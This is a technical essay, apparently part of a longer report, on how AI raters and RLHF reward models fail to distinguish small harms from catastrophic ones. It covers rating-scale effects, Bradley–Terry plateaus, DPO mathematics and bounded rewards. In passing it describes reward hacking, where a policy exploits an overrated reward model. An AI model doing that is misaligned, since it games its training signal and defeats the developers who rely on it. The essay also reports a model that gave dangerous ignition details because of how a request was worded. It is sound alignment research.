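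An AI rater that has judged a harm correctly must still turn that judgement into a score, and the score depends partly on the direction of the scale. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed the numbers on rating scales but kept the verbal descriptions, so that "excellent" moved from 5 to 1. They then converted the scores back, so a judge that followed the descriptions would reach the same verdict on both scales.

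AI judges do not always give the same score twice, so the researchers compared the effect of the reversal with each judge's ordinary inconsistency. They tested seven judges on five sets of replies and summaries, and in 34 of the 35 combinations the reversal caused more disagreement than this inconsistency would explain. Google's Gemma-4-31B repeated its scores for summaries 97.7% of the time, but only 80.8% of its scores stayed the same after the reversal. In a benchmark that covers many abilities, safety was the second most affected.

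This matters for harm because harm scales, unlike quality scales, usually give the highest number to the worst outcome. A judge that associates high numbers with good replies might give dangerous replies too low a harm score. The researchers did not test that explanation or vary the size of a harm. But an error of one point is serious on the PKU-SafeRLHF scale, where one point separates a single death from large-scale casualties. Averaging the scores from both scale directions brought the judges closer to human ratings in 13 of 14 cases, but required running each judge twice.

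The range of the scale also affects an AI rater's scores. The same laboratory had GPT-5-mini score identical replies on thirteen scales and converted all the scores to a range from 0 to 100. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that 14.2% of the scores differed by more than 10 points from those on a 0–5 scale. Unusual endpoints had the largest effect. On a scale from 6.0 to 7.0, 16% of scores shifted by more than 10 points, compared with 82% on a scale from 6.2 to 7.2. A plausible reason is that the model gives an excellent reply a round 7, which is only 80% of the way up the second scale. A developer who widens the scale to make room for larger harms therefore cannot assume that an AI rater's existing judgements will carry over.

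AI judges can score consistently and still miss changes that matter. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited scientific claims in ways that either preserved the meaning or made the claim go further than its evidence. At a setting where seven AI judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the edits that preserved meaning, they changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that overstated the claim. They were better at detecting that a claim covered more cases, such as all river basins instead of one, than that it had become more certain. This is mildly encouraging for ratings of harm, because a rise in the number of victims also widens what a sentence covers. A direct test would apply the same method to replies and change only the number of people harmed.

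### One reply at a time or in batches

Developers use both pairwise comparison and one-at-a-time scoring. According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), comparing replies in pairs is central to collecting preferences, while scoring them one at a time is more important for reward modelling and rubric grading. Rubric grading of harm is therefore likely to score replies one at a time, the condition in which the money ratings changed least with size.

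AI judges that score one reply at a time can give good and worse replies nearly the same score, even when size is not involved. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that twelve AI judges nearly always gave good replies high scores and gave worse replies only slightly lower ones. On a five-point scale, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored the better reply higher in only about half of the pairs. The problem varies by model. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), judges from the Qwen family put most mathematical solutions near 10 out of 10, while OpenAI's open models used much of the scale.

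Rating replies in batches lets the rater compare them, which probably helps with size as it did with money. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) cites several studies in which models judged more reliably when they evaluated items together. But its own method for scoring a batch sometimes favoured giving every item the same label, regardless of content. If something similar happened with a batch of harmful replies, it would remove the differences that batching was supposed to bring out.

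The other items in a batch can also shift a score for bad reasons. *Scoring, Reasoning, and Selecting the Best!* (2025) notes that models tend to favour replies at the beginning or end of a group. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had six AI judges score the same answers with and without seeing other people's supposed opinions. Those opinions shifted the scores in opposite directions for different judges. Models may also become more lenient towards harm when they read more at once. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025), models labelled more sentences harmful when they saw each one alone than within a long text.

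A larger problem is that scores from different batches may not be comparable. Suppose an AI rater scores harms from 0 to 100, giving the worst harm in each batch 100 and scaling the rest in proportion to their size. Kimi-k2.5 seems to have done roughly this with money. The second and third columns below show this rater's scores, rounded to whole numbers. The last column shows the scores of a rater that instead adds the same number of points for each tenfold increase in size.

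| Deaths | Proportional, worst harm is 10 deaths | Proportional, worst harm is 10 million deaths | Equal steps, worst harm is 10 million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 | 14 |
| 10,000 | Not in batch | 0 | 57 |
| 10,000,000 | Not in batch | 100 | 100 |

Ten deaths gets the highest score in one batch and the lowest in the other, so a reward model trained on both would receive contradictory labels. The proportional rater also creates a new plateau at the bottom of the scale, where one death and ten thousand deaths both score 0. Proportional ratings work for sums that differ 60-fold, but a scale of 101 whole numbers cannot represent ratios of a million to one. For harms that vary this widely, it is more useful to raise the score by the same amount for each tenfold increase in size. The developer can then decide separately how much worse each step is.

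A developer could make batches comparable by putting the same few reference harms in each one, with death tolls that span the whole range. The money experiment suggests this might help even when the AI rater scores only one new reply at a time, since showing a model its earlier ratings made its new ones more sensitive to size. The gain was partial and varied a lot between runs, so a developer would need to repeat the ratings and change the order of the examples. Each batch would also have to mix replies to different prompts, since replies to a single prompt usually put similar numbers of people at risk.

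A model's uncertainty about a score can provide some further detail with little extra computation. Most systems keep only the model's most likely score. *TrustJudge* (2025) proposes averaging all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If a model gives one harm a 90% chance of scoring 3 and a 10% chance of scoring 4, and gives another a 60% chance of scoring 3 and a 40% chance of scoring 4, the most likely score is 3 for both, but the averages are 3.1 and 3.4. The method cannot help when the definitions put both harms in the top grade and the model gives that grade all of the probability.

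## From flat ratings to a flat reward: the mathematics

Whether flat ratings produce a flat reward depends on how developers turn ratings into rewards. The reward can plateau because the rating scale has a top grade, raters cannot tell two harms apart, or they agree too well about which harm is worse. A short formula then gives the plateau's effect on the policy.

The effect matters most when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose an AI agent dealing with a leaking chemical tank can propose either of two plans. Reply A will certainly injure 10 people. Reply B has a 1% chance of injuring 10 million people and otherwise injures nobody. On average B injures 100,000 people, 10,000 times as many as A. Suppose the reward is 0 if nobody is hurt, −2 if 10 people are injured and −3 if 10 million are. These rewards are invented, but a developer could get them by negating the grades in PKU-SafeRLHF, where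 2 covers serious damage to individuals and 3 covers large-scale casualties.

### A scale with a top grade

A developer can train a reward model to predict grades directly by penalizing its squared error. The average penalty is lowest when the model predicts the average grade, so all harms that every rater puts in the top grade get the same reward, −3.

Disagreement between raters can smooth the steps between grades. If 30% of raters give a thousand injuries a 2 and the rest give them a 3, the average is 2.7, so the reward falls gradually instead of in jumps. But no average can exceed 3, and the plateau still begins at the size where every rater chooses the top grade.

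Other developers convert the scores into choices. Lambert and colleagues note that these developers often record only which reply was better and drop the difference in score. They then record a reply graded 0 as beating a reply graded 1 in the same way as it beats a reply graded 3. The size of the reward gap has to come from the Bradley–Terry formula instead.

### Raters who cannot tell two harms apart

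If raters see no difference between a thousand injuries and 10 million, about half of them will choose each reply. The Bradley–Terry reward gap is then ln(50/50), which is zero, so both harms get the same reward.

An even split can also occur when half the raters firmly prefer one reply and half firmly prefer the other, perhaps because one reply harms more people and the other harms children. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference learning, reports that identifying such groups of raters requires rankings of three or more replies rather than choices between two. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) uses a version of the Bradley–Terry formula that allows for ties, which could help distinguish raters who see no difference from raters who disagree.

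Raters who lean only slightly towards the smaller harm can still produce a reward that keeps falling as the harm grows, because reward gaps add up along a chain of comparisons. Suppose 60 of 100 raters choose the smaller harm whenever the larger one is ten times as big. Each tenfold step then has a reward gap of ln(60/40), or about 0.41. The six steps from 10 injuries to 10 million add up to 2.4, and the formula predicts that 92% of raters would prefer the reply that injures 10.

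### Raters who agree too well

Raters' comparisons can fail to reflect the size of a harm even when almost all raters choose the less harmful reply. Suppose 99 in 100 raters prefer a reply that harms 10 people to one that harms 1,000, and 99 in 100 also prefer it to one that harms 10 million. The replies that harm 1,000 and 10 million people then get the same reward, because each is ln 99, or about 4.6, below the reward for the first reply.

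The larger harm would get a gap twice as large only if 9,801 of every 9,802 raters preferred the reply that harms 10 people. Raters are unlikely to be that consistent. The one in a hundred who chose the larger harm may have misread the text or clicked the wrong button, and these mistakes won't necessarily become rarer as the number of victims rises.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that the formula gives equal importance to correcting an obvious spelling error and correcting dangerous medical advice, because nearly everyone prefers the corrected reply in both cases.

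Comparing the two large harms with each other would remove the plateau. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that training fits the Bradley–Terry model as closely as possible to the observed choices, with each pair's weight depending on how often it appears. Suppose 99 in 100 raters also prefer harm to 1,000 people over harm to 10 million, and all three pairs appear equally often. No set of rewards matches all three shares exactly. The best fit puts a gap of 3.9 both between 10 and 1,000 victims and between 1,000 and 10 million. The reward now falls by the same amount at each step, although the first step multiplies the harm by 100 and the second by 10,000.

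These calculations assume that many raters judge the same pair. Whitfill and Slocum note that real datasets typically contain only one judgement per pair, so the reward model must estimate the share of raters who prefer each reply from similar pairs. Small samples also exaggerate agreement. If 80% of all raters would prefer a reply, a group of five will still prefer it unanimously about a third of the time. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that the reward gap that best fits a unanimous choice is infinite. Reward models avoid infinite gaps because they fit the data imperfectly and developers restrain them during training. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) adds a term to the training penalty that limits how far the gap grows as agreement approaches 100%.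 The size of the gap between a mild harm and a catastrophe may then depend more on such training choices than on the raters.

Small errors in learning near-unanimous preferences can even create or remove a plateau. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, give an example that translates easily into injuries. Suppose 99% of raters prefer a reply that injures 10 people to one that injures 10 million, and 98% prefer a reply that injures 1,000 to the one that injures 10 million. One reward model learns 99.99% for the first share and another learns 98.01%, each about 1% away from the data. For a choice between 10 injuries and 1,000, the first model predicts that 99.5% of raters would prefer 10 injuries, while the second predicts an even split. (The paper prints 96% for the first prediction, but its formula gives 99.5%.)

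### Harms under different prompts

The data have a further gap because raters usually compare replies to the same prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, show that adding the same number to the rewards of all replies to one prompt changes none of the predicted choices. If one prompt concerns a kitchen accident and another an epidemic, the comparisons therefore don't determine which prompt's worst reply should have the lower reward.

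This missing information does no harm in an ideal case. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that adding the same number to the reward for every reply to a prompt leaves the best policy unchanged, because the policy only chooses between replies to the same prompt. The reward gaps between those replies do matter, and they still measure agreement among raters. If 99 in 100 raters prefer the harmless reply under both prompts, avoiding 10 injuries in the kitchen raises the reward as much as avoiding 10 million in the epidemic.

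Real training also makes trade-offs between prompts, because one network has to learn all of them. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out comparisons during a run of direct preference optimization. The average training penalty fell, but for 27% of the prompts it ended higher than it started. Training improved some replies at the expense of others without any data on which improvements mattered most. Whitfill and Slocum also prove that no method that uses only choices between replies can always find the best model.

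### What training does with a plateau

For any reward, Rafailov and colleagues give the policy that best balances a high reward against the penalty for straying from the reference model:

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here π_ref(y) is the probability of reply y under the reference model, π\*(y) is its probability under the best policy, r(y) is its reward, and β is the strength of the penalty, as before. Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, so researchers often leave it out and write π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β).

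The proof takes only a few steps. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β ln(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z.

Training maximises the average of r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)), where π is the policy. Substituting the expression for r(y) turns this average into β ln Z minus β times the average of ln(π(y)/π\*(y)). The second average is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between π and π\*, which measures how much the two distributions differ. It is never negative, and it is zero only when they are identical. The total is therefore highest when the policy equals π\*.

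Dividing the formula for one reply by the formula for another removes Z:

π\*(B)/π\*(A) = π_ref(B)/π_ref(A) × exp((r(B) − r(A))/β)

When two replies have the same reward, the last factor is exp(0), which is 1. The policy therefore keeps the reference model's odds between replies on the same plateau. Suppose the reference model has three possible replies to a prompt, and β is 0.5.

| Injuries | Reward | Probability before training | Probability after training |
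|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50% | 99.75% |
| 1,000 | −3 | 40% | 0.20% |
| 10 million | −3 | 10% | 0.05% |

Training makes both harmful replies rare, but the less harmful one remains exactly four times as likely as the more harmful one. If the more harmful reply had been more likely under the reference model, it would also be more likely after training.

A plateau is therefore fairly harmless when a safe reply is available and the outcomes are certain. It matters more when every option causes some harm, as with the chemical tank, or when a reply that usually does no harm occasionally causes a catastrophe.

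### A certain small harm against an unlikely large one

Suppose the agent carries out its plan during training and is rewarded for the outcome. Training maximises average reward, so a plan with uncertain results is scored by its expected reward. Reply A gets −2, and Reply B gets 0.01 × (−3) + 0.99 × 0 = −0.03. B's expected reward is higher by 1.97, and exp(1.97/0.5) is about 51.

Training therefore multiplies the odds of B over A by about 51, even though B's expected injuries are 10,000 times A's. If the reference model proposed B once for every 100 times it proposed A, the best policy would propose B about 51 times for every 100 proposals of A, or roughly one time in three.

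Changing β alters the size of the shift but not its direction. Training multiplies the odds by about 2.7 when β is 2 and by about 360 million when β is 0.1. Raising β strengthens the penalty for diverging from the reference model, which helps only by keeping the policy closer to that model.

The result would be worse if near-unanimous choices had given both harms the same reward. Suppose 99 in 100 raters prefer a harmless outcome to 10 injuries, and 99 in 100 prefer it to 10 million. If the harmless outcome has a reward of 0, both harms get −4.6. Reply A then gets −4.6 and reply B gets about −0.05, so training multiplies the odds of B by roughly 9,000.

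These multipliers describe the best possible policy. Real training only approaches it, because developers stop early and the policy sees a limited number of examples. But training pushes the policy in the same direction from the start.

### Ranking every harm correctly is not enough

Removing the plateau does not necessarily solve the problem. Suppose the reward is 0 when nobody is injured, −1 for one injury, and one point lower for every tenfold increase in injuries. This logarithmic penalty ranks every harm correctly. Ten injuries still get −2, and 10 million get −8. Reply B now has an expected reward of −0.08, and training multiplies its odds by about 47, barely less than before.

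A wins only if the penalty for 10 million injuries is more than 100 times the penalty for 10, because the catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening. The table compares several rules that all give 10 injuries a reward of −2.

| How the penalty grows | Reward for 10 million injuries | Expected reward of B | Odds of B over A multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades from 0 to 3 | −3 | −0.03 | 51 |
| One point per tenfold increase | −8 | −0.08 | 47 |
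| Power law, exponent 0.17 | −21 | −0.21 | 36 |
| Power law, exponent 0.5 | −2,000 | −20 | Almost 0 |
| In proportion to injuries | −2,000,000 | −20,000 | Almost 0 |

Under a power law, the reward favours A only if the exponent exceeds one third. The American crime survey gave exponents of 0.17 to 0.30 for deaths in a bombing, depending on the calculation, so a reward that copied those judgements would favour B. The square-root rule that psychologists proposed for the death tolls of wars has an exponent of one half, so it would favour A. But if the chance of catastrophe were one in 10,000, that rule would also favour B, even though B would still injure 100 times as many people as A on average.

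A correct ranking of outcomes is enough for an agent to choose the best action when each action has only one possible outcome, but not when chance affects what happens next. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much different kinds of data can reveal about a reward, even when the data are unlimited. Choices by raters who never make mistakes reveal only a ranking. If raters make mistakes in exactly the way the Bradley–Terry model assumes, more often when two rewards are close, their choices also reveal the sizes of the gaps between rewards. Skalse and colleagues stress that this extra information depends heavily on the assumed form of the mistakes.

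Choices between gambles would reveal how much worse one harm is than another, even if raters made no mistakes. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person whose choices between gambles meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximising the average of some numerical score. These choices determine the score except for its zero point and unit. A developer could ask raters what chance of injuring 10 million people would be as bad as injuring 10 for certain. If 10 injuries have a reward of −2 and a rater answers "one in 10,000", the reward for 10 million injuries must be −20,000. A rater who counted every injury equally would answer "one in a million".

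People may not be able to answer such questions consistently. Lambert and colleagues argue that the theorem overlooks how preferences shift over time and with context. They also note that the way options appear on a screen affects what people choose. Olivola and Sagara found that people's willingness to risk lives depends on which death tolls they have recently seen.

### When raters judge the risk itself

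One objection to the worked example is that raters usually score the text of a reply, not its consequences. A rater may see that reply B puts 10 million people at risk and give it −3 straight away. A's reward is then higher by 1, and training multiplies the odds of B by exp(−2), or about 0.14.

One advantage of having raters read the plan is that they can object to the danger before an accident happens. An agent that learns only from outcomes may never encounter the catastrophe. If it tries B 100 times, there is a 37% chance that nobody gets hurt, and then even a penalty proportional to injuries would have no effect.

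But the protection depends on how raters treat small probabilities. A rater who considers 1% negligible might give B a −1, in which case training multiplies B's odds by about 7. Ratings of risk can also fail to reflect the size of the catastrophe. A rater may give −3 to both a 1% chance of injuring 10 million people and a 1% chance of injuring a thousand, so the policy keeps the reference model's odds between them. And many replies don't state the risk. An answer to a chemistry question seldom includes the probability that someone will misuse it or the number of people who would be hurt, so the rater has to guess both.

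A second objection is that the reward model may fill in distinctions that the labels lack. It can output any value between or beyond the labels it was trained on. If the training data include harms to 10, 100 and 1,000 people with steadily falling rewards, the model may extend the trend to harms to 10 million people.

Whether the reward model learns a flat reward depends on the data. Many examples of large harms with the same label of −3 would push it towards a flat prediction. Comparisons constrain it less. When 99 in 100 raters prefer one reply, the average training penalty is lowest, at 0.056, when the two replies' rewards differ by 4.6. Doubling that gap raises the penalty only to 0.092, while shrinking it to zero raises the penalty to 0.69. A network that tends to give larger harms lower rewards could therefore keep much of that tendency with only a small increase in the penalty.

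If the reward for 10 injuries is −2, the reward for 10 million would have to fall below −200 to change the outcome for the chemical tank. A reward model filling in the gaps in its labels would not predict such a number when the labels go no lower than −3.

### The case for bounded rewards

Letting rewards grow without limit creates a different danger. Reward models make mistakes, and a policy can learn to produce replies that the reward model overrates, which researchers call *reward hacking*. The higher the mistaken reward, the more the policy gains from exploiting the error.

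Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) give the strongest experimental evidence for limiting rewards in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, with proximal policy optimization, a common training algorithm in which a second network, the *critic*, learns to predict rewards. Very large rewards make the critic's task harder and cause erratic changes in the policy. They tried several ways of transforming the reward before training. The AI judge DeepSeek-V3 then compared each trained model's replies with those of the same model before reinforcement learning, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement.

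| Reward used in training | Win rate, adjusted for length |
|---|---|
| Original reward | 0.1% |
| Limited to one standard deviation around the running average | 0.0% |
| Rescaled between the lowest and highest rewards so far | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the difference from a reference reply | 70.8% |

With the original reward, the reward model's score kept rising while the replies got worse. The last method applies the sigmoid, the S-shaped function in the Bradley–Terry formula, so its reward is the predicted probability that a reply would beat one from the reference model. That probability always lies between 0 and 1. Limiting the reward to a band around its average failed, possibly because the band rose with the average and so set no lasting ceiling. In a separate test, a fixed ceiling reduced reward hacking. The sigmoid made less difference with a training algorithm called GRPO, which supports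 the researchers' view that much of the benefit comes from steadying the critic.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds for limiting the reward. As agreement among raters approaches 100%, the Bradley–Terry reward gap between two replies grows without bound and eventually outweighs any penalty for moving away from the reference model. They propose using the probability that a reply beats a typical alternative as the reward. The largest possible gap is then 1, so with β at 0.5 training can multiply the odds between two replies by at most exp(2), or about 7.4. With the Bradley–Terry reward, training would multiply those odds by 9,801 when 99 in 100 raters prefer the same reply. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) makes the same argument about direct preference optimization, where nothing limits the implied reward.

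These limits are a drawback when the size of a difference matters. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues derive from their proposal a method that trains directly on comparisons. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that this method sets the same target gap for every pair, whether the better response corrects a spelling error or a medical danger.

The sigmoid also flattens the bottom of the scale, where the harmful replies are. Suppose two replies fall 4.6 and 9.2 points below the reference reply. With the original reward and β at 0.5, training would multiply the odds of the less harmful one by about 9,800. The sigmoid turns the two rewards into 0.01 and 0.0001, and training then raises those odds by only 2%.

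The evidence from Fu and colleagues concerns rewards that are too high, so it does not require such a low limit on penalties. In a separate test, they capped high rewards but not negative ones. A developer could do the same and let penalties grow with the harm. But large penalties might destabilize the critic just as large rewards do, and Fu and colleagues did not test that design with harms of different sizes.

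Developers of game-playing agents have faced this trade-off since at least 2013. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, a step known as clipping, because scores varied so much between games. The paper acknowledged that an agent trained this way cannot distinguish rewards of different sizes. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) explain that a clipped agent maximises how often it gets rewards instead of their total, and sometimes behaves in qualitatively different ways as a result. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, the agent received a reward of 1 for eating a ghost, which can earn 1,600 points in the game.

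*Return-based Scaling* (2021) notes that clipping tends to give good results on Atari because collecting many rewards, regardless of size, fits the design of many of the games. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists Bowling, Centipede and Ms. Pac-Man as games where clipping is known to hurt performance. Similarly, an agent that tries to prevent as many harmful incidents as possible, whatever their size, would do well if incidents were about equally bad, but badly if a few caused most of the injuries.

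Training can be stable without clipping. Van Hasselt and colleagues rescaled the agent's learning targets using their running average and spread, and adjusted the network so that its predictions in the original units stayed the same. This kept large rewards larger than small ones without reducing overall performance. Rescaling steadies learning but doesn't correct a mistaken reward, so it would not by itself prevent reward hacking.

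The limit on penalties determines how likely a catastrophe can be before B scores worse than A. If the worst possible reward is −3, B scores higher than A, which has a penalty of 2, whenever B's chance of catastrophe is below two thirds. With a limit of −200, that threshold falls to 1%, and with −20,000 it falls to one in 10,000. The threshold also determines how accurate the reward model has to be. With a limit of −20,000, a reward model that mistakes one harmless reply in 10,000 for a catastrophe gives harmless replies an average penalty of 2, the same as for injuring 10 people.

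## Training experiments that add information about strength or severity

Several research teams have tried adding information to training that ordinary comparisons leave out, such as how much better one reply is or how serious a violation is. The results suggest that information about strength helps a model correct its most important mistakes first. But none of the experiments varied the number of people a reply could harm, and most of their rating scales have a top or bottom grade that would cover harms of very different sizes.

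### Why choices alone cannot identify the best model

Whitfill and Slocum's theorem about ordinal data concerns the choice between whole models. Suppose two models answer the same three prompts. Model A gives sound medical advice on one prompt, where model B gives dangerous advice, but B's replies to the other two have slightly better style. Raters who compare the replies prompt by prompt will prefer B on two of the three. If the developer values the better medical advice at 100 and each improvement in style at 0.2, A is far better overall.

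According to the theorem, no training method that uses only ordinal data can pick the best available model for every possible set of preferences. The proof needs only two models and two prompts. Model 1 gives the better reply to the first prompt, and model 2 gives the better reply to the second. Two developers agree on which reply to each prompt is better but disagree about which prompt matters more, so one prefers model 1 overall and the other prefers model 2. Because their comparisons are identical, any method must give them the same model, which is the wrong one for one of them, no matter how many comparisons they provide.

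The theorem assumes that comparisons contain no errors, so it omits the information about preference strength that raters' errors would carry if those errors followed the Bradley–Terry model. Whitfill and Slocum reply that the preference strengths they measured were more tightly bunched than the model implies. This is weak evidence, because the model describes how answers to a single pair vary, and they measured strengths across many different pairs.

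### What people would pay for a better reply

To measure strength of preference, Whitfill and Slocum asked raters to state the most they would happily spend to get the better of two replies instead of the worse one, though no money changed hands. Five raters, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, gave more than 25,000 judgements. The pairs of replies came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and from an Anthropic dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. The raters said that the extra question added roughly 6–10% to the time each comparison took.

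The method then trains the policy with a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO). For a better reply y′, a worse reply y and a stated payment w, the training penalty is

(β ln(π(y′)/π_ref(y′)) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − w)²

The first two terms give the difference in reward that the policy implies, so the penalty is lowest when this difference equals the payment. A payment of 5 sets a target difference five times as large as a payment of 1, whereas ordinary DPO counts each as a single win. Whitfill and Slocum prove that a reward fitted to such payments would identify the best model if the data covered every prompt and every pair of replies, and if the payments measured value correctly.

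In the most direct test, two models differed on only three prompts, so raters could judge each model as a whole. Training adjusted a single number, the weight on one model relative to the other. In 90.3% of 401 cases, the payment-based method favoured the model that the rater preferred, compared with 83.3% for ordinary DPO. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, with the payment-based method right in 44 and ordinary DPO right in 16. These counts overlap because both methods were counted as right when the rater had no preference.

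This is good evidence that people's payments for three replies predict which set of three they prefer. It is weaker evidence about training, which normally adjusts millions of parameters or more. The researchers also piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded one that looked promising, and this selection may exaggerate the difference.

A second experiment trained a seven-billion-parameter language model on simulated preferences. An existing reward model supplied the true value of each reply, so the payments contained no human error. The payment-based method achieved a 50% higher average reward than ordinary DPO, and its advantage was largest when one reply was much better than the other.

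The third experiment used the real payments to train the same kind of model.

| Measure | Ordinary DPO | Payment-based DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with raters' choices | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Agreement, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Agreement, weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Agreement when the better reply has better substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Agreement when the better reply has better style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
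| Wins on Arena-Hard, a test against GPT-4 | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The AI model Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged how important each improvement was and whether it concerned substance or style. Payment-based training hardly changed how often the model agreed with raters overall, but it increased agreement in the cases they cared about most. It did worse on style, probably because raters paid little for better style. A developer concerned about harm would accept worse results on style in exchange for that increase. The size of the benefit is uncertain because it depended on β, the strength of the penalty for straying from the reference model. With β at 0.01, payment-based DPO agreed with raters 65% of the time and ordinary DPO 50%. With β at 0.25, both agreed only 34% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

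#### Payments for large harms

Willingness to pay is also the measure in which economists first documented scope insensitivity. Suppose a rater would pay $1 to replace a reply that endangers ten people, and the payment grows 1.65-fold each time the number of people rises tenfold, as in the drinking-water study. The rater would then pay about $20 to replace a reply that endangers ten million. Training on these payments would favour a model that corrects 21 replies that each endanger ten people, 210 people in total, over a model that corrects the one reply that endangers ten million.

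Even these payments would improve on ordinary comparisons, which count every correction equally and so would favour correcting just two of the smaller dangers. But Whitfill and Slocum's proof that payments identify the best model assumes that each payment equals the true value of the better reply, and scope insensitivity is a reason to doubt that assumption for the largest harms.

Whitfill and Slocum do not report how payments varied with the size of a harm, and neither of their two published examples involves harm. In one, a rater gave a full answer about data structures a high value of 6.34 because the alternative was an error message. In the other, a rater valued a more formal description of the nuclear family at 0.13.

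Extreme payments were rare, even after the researchers put all the raters on a common scale. If the dataset contained many harms to millions of people and raters paid in proportion, some payments should have been enormous. So either such harms are rare in the data, or raters would not pay much more to prevent them than to prevent smaller ones. The researchers also asked raters what a reply was worth to them, whereas dangerous instructions mostly harm other people.

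People can also put a dollar value on a whole model, which avoids adding up the values of separate replies. In *PRISM-X* (2026), participants talked to four models side by side and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each, from $0 to $10. The $10 limit would hide a very large difference between models, and participants had only four conversations with each model, too few to reveal a rare but catastrophic reply.

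### How strongly raters prefer a reply

An older approach asks raters to describe the strength of a preference in words. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had raters say whether one reply was slightly better, better or much better than another. The researchers coded these answers as m = 1, 2 and 3, and tested two ways of using m to train a reward model. In the formulas below, σ is the sigmoid function and Δ is the preferred reply's reward minus the other reply's.

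| Method | Training penalty | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −log σ(Δ) | 91.5% | 90.5% |
| Margin | −log σ(Δ − m) | 91.5% | 94.6% |
| Scaled | −m × log σ(Δ) | 92.7% | 93.2% |

With a margin, the reward gap for a "much better" reply has to be two points larger than the gap for a "slightly better" one to get the same penalty. Scaling the penalty has the same effect as including each "much better" comparison three times. This gives strong preferences more weight when the reward model cannot fit every comparison, but it does not directly specify a larger gap.

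Both methods improved accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. The differences were smaller when training started from a reward model that had already learned to predict helpfulness scores. In that case, safety accuracy was 93.7% for the ordinary method, 94.0% for the margin and 94.3% for scaling. The safety part tests whether a reward model prefers a refusal to a reply that complies with an unsafe request, so these results don't show whether the reward falls further when more people are in danger.

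Three labels also can't distinguish a large difference from a much larger one. A harmless reply is "much better" than one that endangers ten people and than one that endangers ten million, so both comparisons get a 3. Raters also didn't agree closely about strength. Their agreement was 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and it rose to 0.88 only after the researchers removed outlying answers and pairs without a clear winner.

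In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) estimated preference strength without asking raters for it. They trained an initial reward model on ordinary comparisons, kept the pairs with the largest and most consistent reward gaps, and trained again. This improved the models, but the gaps still mainly reflected agreement. When GPT-4 judged a sample of pairs twelve times each, it gave the same answer all twelve times on more than half of the pairs in the fifth with the largest gaps, compared with fewer than 40% in the fifth with the smallest. Keeping only pairs with similar gaps could also remove the variation that a reward model needs to distinguish a small harm from a large one.

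In *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) taught a reward model about severity by varying the rules instead of the replies. A language model listed types of violation within a category such as violence, and ranked them by repeatedly picking the most severe one left. It then wrote stricter versions of the rules, which forbade more of these types, and more lenient versions, which forbade fewer. The reward model learned from pairs of these versions applied to the same conversation. The researchers checked 100 pairs by hand, and 85% had the intended order.

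Their list ranks kinds of violation, not numbers of victims. A developer could apply the same method to rules that forbid help with attacks on more than ten, a thousand or a million people. This would teach a reward model the order of the harms, but the developer would still have to decide how much the rewards for those harms should differ.

### Safe-completion training

OpenAI used a graded safety score to train GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain that earlier models learned to comply or refuse based on the user's apparent intent, which made them easy to mislead. OpenAI's o3 gave full technical details for igniting a firework material from a distance, but refused a more suspiciously worded request for the same information.

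*Safe-completion training* scores the reply instead of the request. Each reply gets a helpfulness score and a safety score, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product. Replies that fully comply with OpenAI's policy get a safety score of 1, borderline violations of low severity get a score in between, and severe or definite violations get 0. A reply can earn helpfulness by answering the question or by offering a safe alternative. The scores below are invented.

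| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful general answer | 0.7 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Detailed answer with a minor violation | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| Refusal without explanation | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Instructions that could kill ten people | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
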